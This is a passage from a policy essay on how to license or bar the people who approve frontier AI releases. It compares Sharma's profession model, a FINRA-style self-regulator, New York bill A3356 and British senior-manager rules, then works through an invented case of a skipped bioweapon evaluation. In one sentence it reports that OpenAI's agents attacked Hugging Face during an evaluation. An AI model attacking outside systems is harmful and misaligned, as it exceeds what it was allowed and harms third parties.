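Sharma also proposes a way to assign responsibility in large teams, where everyone can blame a mistake on somebody else. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any errors. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this excuse, holding that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every part of the structure. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final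 approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from its training data to its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

Under that rule, a regulator could act against the person who approved the release without first finding out which of two engineers faked a test. But the rule is close to a position-based ground, because the approver would answer even for a lie she could not have detected. A fair tribunal would have to consider that when choosing the penalty.

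Sharma's proposal could leave some frontier AI work unlicensed. She would exempt research labs and open-source work because the people doing it are not selling a product to the public. She would also let the board decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. If the board had classed that evaluation as research, the person who authorised it would not have needed a licence.

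### Licensing the people who sign evaluations

Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a much narrower licence. Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under a federal supervisor. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and those who sign required evaluations could need a licence from the SRO. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they could take it with them to another employer.

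Thomas does not say what an officer would have to do to lose her licence, or how sure the SRO would have to be that she had done it. His enforcement system deals with developers. Examiners would audit a company's practices and try to settle disputes by getting the problem fixed. The SRO could order extra testing or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would handle serious cases and could suspend a released model or impose a large fine. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

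A licence to sign evaluations also does not address releases that nobody signed. If a developer skips the evaluation, its safety officer has not certified anything false. The law would have to forbid any release without the officer's signature and specify who is responsible for breaking that rule.

### New York's licensing bill

The New York State Legislature's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (A3356) would require the operator of a "high-risk" AI system to get a licence from the Secretary of State. The definition of "high-risk" is broad enough to cover software that trades shares or profiles people for advertising. The operator could be an individual, but for a frontier model it would be a company.

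The bill gives the Secretary an indirect way to remove someone from a licensed company, although it does not provide for an order barring a named person from working for one. The Secretary could refuse a licence if the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone "associated with" it, did not justify public confidence, and could later revoke a licence because of any fact that would clearly have justified refusing it. A developer could therefore face losing its licence unless its chief executive left.

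This would be a powerful threat, and the executive would have little protection against it. The bill does not define "associated", so an investor or a consultant might count. It gives the respondent in a hearing a lawyer and the right to question witnesses, but in a case about a company's licence the respondent is the company. If the company removed its chief executive to keep its product on sale, she might never get a hearing of her own.

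Another clause works more like an ordinary bar. After a hearing finds that a system should have had a licence, the Secretary could prohibit people involved in developing it from obtaining one, for that system or in future. The clause sets no maximum length for the prohibition and does not make clear whether those people must have known that the system needed a licence. They could still work for a company that already had a licence, unless the Secretary decided that their presence made the company unfit.

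The department would decide cases on the preponderance of the evidence and would not have to follow the ordinary rules of evidence. A company would normally get 15 days' notice of a hearing, and its first appeal would go back to the same department.

In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend a licence for up to 30 days without notice or a hearing. The department could also order a summary suspension with no fixed time limit if public safety "imperatively requires" it, but would then have to bring and decide a case promptly. New York lost the case of the horse trainer John Barchi partly because its law set no deadline for his hearing, so a deadline in days would be safer than "promptly". Both powers would suspend the company's licence, even if the danger came from one careless manager.

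A company whose licence the Secretary had revoked could get a new one once the grounds for refusing it no longer applied. The bill sets no waiting period, so a developer could be licensed again soon after dismissing the person the Secretary considered unfit.

The bill threatens individuals more directly with criminal charges. An officer, director or employee could be guilty of a crime for wilfully or negligently letting high-risk source code spread beyond anyone's control, or for knowingly operating a prohibited system. Once the Secretary ordered a company to stop running a prohibited system, the law would presume that the company's officers and directors knew about the system unless they showed otherwise.

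Operators would also need an ethics and risk board of at least five people, none of them officers or directors of the company. A member who misrepresented a system's risks could go to prison for six months. There is no matching offence for an executive who reads an accurate warning from that board and ignores it.

A3356 does not appear to have become law. Tam's *United States*, a late-2026 survey of American frontier AI rules, lists the RAISE Act as the New York law.

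### The plans modelled on FINRA

Google, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and the US Treasury have all backed a body modelled on FINRA, which disciplines American stockbrokers. According to Thomas, Google published its plan in June 2026. In a July essay, Hassabis called for a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would supervise. He wanted it to start work before the end of the year.

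The same month, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which President Trump had not yet seen.

None of these plans is known to include a sanction on individuals. Thomas complains that earlier proposals do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules. Eastland and Cook describe a regulator that would vet models, but mention no penalty for individuals. The lack of any mention is fairly weak evidence, because a summary can easily leave out a clause about individuals. But it would be odd to copy FINRA without its power to bar individuals.

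In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration "could soon converge" on a regulator of this kind. Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with six companies in September.

On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by former SEC chairman Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Bessent is also a member (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has 120 days to deliver a report (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task*, 2026), so the report is due around February 1, 2027.

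Clayton has so far talked about companies. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he tells developers whose products hack websites that "you are responsible", and the task force is considering whether to make them report incidents. There appears to have been no public decision on the Treasury-backed plan since July. According to Tam, the bills in Congress that would require audits and evaluations before release have not become law either.

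Creating an SRO would still leave open which powers it should have. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Issuing licences to safety officers could be part of that role, but a public official should decide whether to take a licence away for years, given the constitutional limits on private regulators.

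### The lack of settled standards

A tribunal judging a surgeon can compare what she did with what other surgeons do. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts can judge AI engineers this way, because the field is young and its experts disagree about standards. Sharma, who reports his objection, thinks it is backwards, because making AI engineering a profession would force engineers to agree on standards.

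She points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Professional standards also allow a doctor to follow a minority view if responsible experts support it. Rules can forbid the worst practices before people agree on the best ones.

This answer suits only some cases. One of her models is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts took six years to write. ChatGPT did not exist six years before late 2026, so a manual for frontier AI written that slowly would be out of date when it appeared.

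Choi's objection is therefore serious when the dispute is about whether an evaluation was good enough, but much weaker when it is about whether the evaluation took place. A law could begin by allowing bars for skipping a required test, inventing a result or hiding a known failure. Bars for poor-quality tests could wait until engineers had something close to an agreed standard.

### Protecting established companies

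Licences can keep competitors out. Sharma quotes a common criticism of licensing, that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Baker Botts' law firm briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

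Thomas replies that taking part in an SRO costs a tiny amount compared with computing at the frontier. The arithmetic supports him. For a start-up that spends $200 million training a model and $1 million a year on a licensed safety officer, the officer's annual cost is half a per cent of the training cost.

The greater danger is that established companies control who gets a licence. If their staff write the examination and only 40 people pass, a start-up may be unable to hire a safety officer at any price. Sharma accepts that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit the number of doctors. She suggests that at least half the members of an AI board should not be practising engineers, and that the government should enforce competition law against the board. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the SRO's board and let the supervisor decide which companies must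 join. A law could also let small developers share a licensed officer.

Governments can avoid most of this problem by barring people without requiring licences. British company directors need no licence, but a court can disqualify them. A similar AI law would let anyone approve a release unless a court had barred them, so newcomers would face almost no obstacles. The drawback is that nobody would check their competence before they started.

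### Taking the blame for an executive

Suppose a chief executive sets a launch date that leaves three days for an evaluation that needs two weeks. The licensed safety officer can refuse to sign, and perhaps lose her job, or sign and risk her licence. If the law licensed only the people who sign, the chief executive would not risk losing a job or a licence.

Supporters of licensing answer that a licence makes it easier to refuse an employer's demands. Sharma compares the engineer to a doctor whose hospital wants her to see twice as many patients. She can reply that this would be malpractice. Under Thomas's plan, safety officers from all the developers would form a committee that could take its concerns straight to the SRO's board.

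This works only if the company cannot quietly find someone else to sign. Suppose it can ask five licensed officers, each with a 20 per cent chance of signing a doubtful evaluation. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one signs is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). A good law would require every refusal to be reported to the regulator, so that the company could not keep asking until somebody agreed.

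The law would also have to reach the executive. The table compares how far the different designs do so.

| Design | Person who signs | Executive above her |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma's licensed profession | Could lose her licence | Within reach only if she needs an engineer's licence herself |
| Thomas's SRO | Could lose her licence, if the SRO requires one | Out of reach, because the other sanctions fall on the company |
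| New York's bill | Her employer could lose its licence because of her | The same, with criminal charges for a few kinds of conduct |
| British rules for senior managers in finance | Her employer must check her fitness every year | Needs approval in advance, and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |

The British arrangement is the best model for AI because it would cover both the safety officer and the executive, with different duties for each. A frontier AI law could require the safety officer to certify that the evaluation took place, and the executive to certify that she had read the result and given the testing team the time it asked for.

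### An invented case

The people, events and probabilities in this case are invented. A law requires developers to test every frontier model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. At one developer, the testing team postpones the test because a training run is using the computers the team needs. The chief executive had refused the team's request for more computers.

Somebody copied the release form from an earlier model, so it still lists the test as complete. The head of deployment signs it below a statement that every required evaluation has taken place. The model goes on sale, and two weeks later an engineer tells the regulator. The company withdraws the model before anyone is hurt.

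The head of testing says he phoned the head of deployment the night before the release and told her that the test had not happened. She says they talked about another product. Phone records show a four-minute call, but the two spoke on most evenings, so the records are weak evidence for either account.

**Role.** She had the power to approve or stop the release, so she held a safety-critical role whatever her job title. The head of testing and the chief executive may have held such roles too, and the regulator should investigate all three.

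**Ground.** A fault-based rule would bar her if she knew the company had skipped the test. A position-based rule would bar her if she was in charge of a release that went out without it.

**Interim suspension.** Another release is due in nine days. The regulator quickly confirms from server records that the test never ran, but it has not yet interviewed the head of testing and thinks it only 40 per cent likely that she knew. That probability is too low for a lasting bar but high enough to stop her from approving releases for a month, on full pay. A judge reviews the suspension within ten days. Under New York's bill, the Secretary could get the same protection only by suspending the company's licence, which would stop everyone's work on the product.

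### Whether she knew

The lasting bar depends on how much the judge believes the head of testing. If he did warn her, he would almost certainly say so, and we put the chance of that at 90 per cent. If he did not, he might still claim that he had, to share the blame, and we put the chance of that at 30 per cent. We also assume that she could have learned of the missing test only from him.

Now imagine 100 cases like this one:

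- She knew in 40 of them, and he says so in 36.
- She did not know in the other 60, and he falsely claims that she did in 18.

So in 54 cases he says he warned her, and in 36 of those he is telling the truth. The judge should therefore think it about 67 per cent likely that she knew.

That is enough for a bar on the balance of probabilities, but not on clear and convincing evidence, if that standard means roughly 75 per cent. So under the fault-based rule, the choice of standard decides the case. Across all 54 cases, the lower standard would bar 36 people who knew and 18 who did not, while the higher standard would let all 36 who knew go back to approving releases.

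Under the position-based rule, the regulator only has to prove that she was in charge and that the test never ran. The server records and the signed form make this about 98 per cent likely, so she loses under either standard of proof.

**Hearing.** The two rules would also produce very different hearings. Under the fault-based rule, her lawyer would need to question the head of testing at length, because the case depends on his memory and he has a reason to lie. If she showed that he had falsely blamed colleagues before, the judge might double the estimated chance of a false claim to 60 per cent. He would then be expected to make that claim in 36 of the 60 cases where she did not know. The chance that she had known would fall to 50 per cent, and she would win under both standards.

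Under the position-based rule, the same questions would make no difference to whether the judge barred her. The hearing might take a morning.

A rule like the one for British senior managers would fall between these two. The regulator would have to prove that she had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the test happened. If she knew it was missing, she plainly had not. If she did not know, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a competent person in her job would have opened the results before signing. The chance that she failed to take reasonable steps is then about 87 per cent (the 67 per cent chance that she knew, plus 60 per cent of the remaining 33), which meets both standards. The judge could bar her without deciding whom to believe about the phone call. She would keep her job if she had checked the results and found a convincing forgery.

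### Length, scope and return

**Length.** The phone call matters again when the judge decides how long to bar her. Signing a statement she knew to be false would be dishonest and might deserve four years, while signing it carelessly might deserve one. The results below assume that the judge applies the same standard of proof to facts that lengthen a bar.

| Rule | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing evidence |
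|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Barred for four years | Not barred |
| Position-based | Barred for four years | Barred for one year |
| Reasonable steps | Barred for four years | Barred for one year |

If the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, all three rules lead to the same bar. The results differ only at the higher standard, where the fault-based rule does not bar her and the other two bar her for a year. A legislature that wants strong protection for the accused without letting careless people return at once could combine the higher standard with the duty to take reasonable steps.

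If she had already spent three months suspended, a one-year bar would have nine months left.

**Scope.** The bar should stop her from approving releases and dangerous tests at any frontier developer. She could still do research, but her replacement should not report to her. If the judge found that she had knowingly signed a false statement, the bar should also stop her from certifying anything to the regulator.

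The chief executive's case is harder. Suppose the evidence makes it 30 per cent likely that he knew the model would be released untested. He would escape the fault-based rule at either standard, and also a position-based rule that named only the person who approves releases, even though he had refused to provide the computers that the test needed. A duty to take reasonable steps would let the regulator ask why he refused and whether he checked how this would affect the test. If he had asked and his staff had told him that the test would still take place, he should probably keep his job.

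**Return.** A one-year bar could expire automatically. If she were barred for four years, she could apply to return at the end of each year. In the meantime, she could show better judgement by writing recommendations for somebody else to approve. The regulator should not require her to admit that she knew about the missing test. On these numbers, there is a one in three chance that she did not know, in which case she would have to lie to get her job back.
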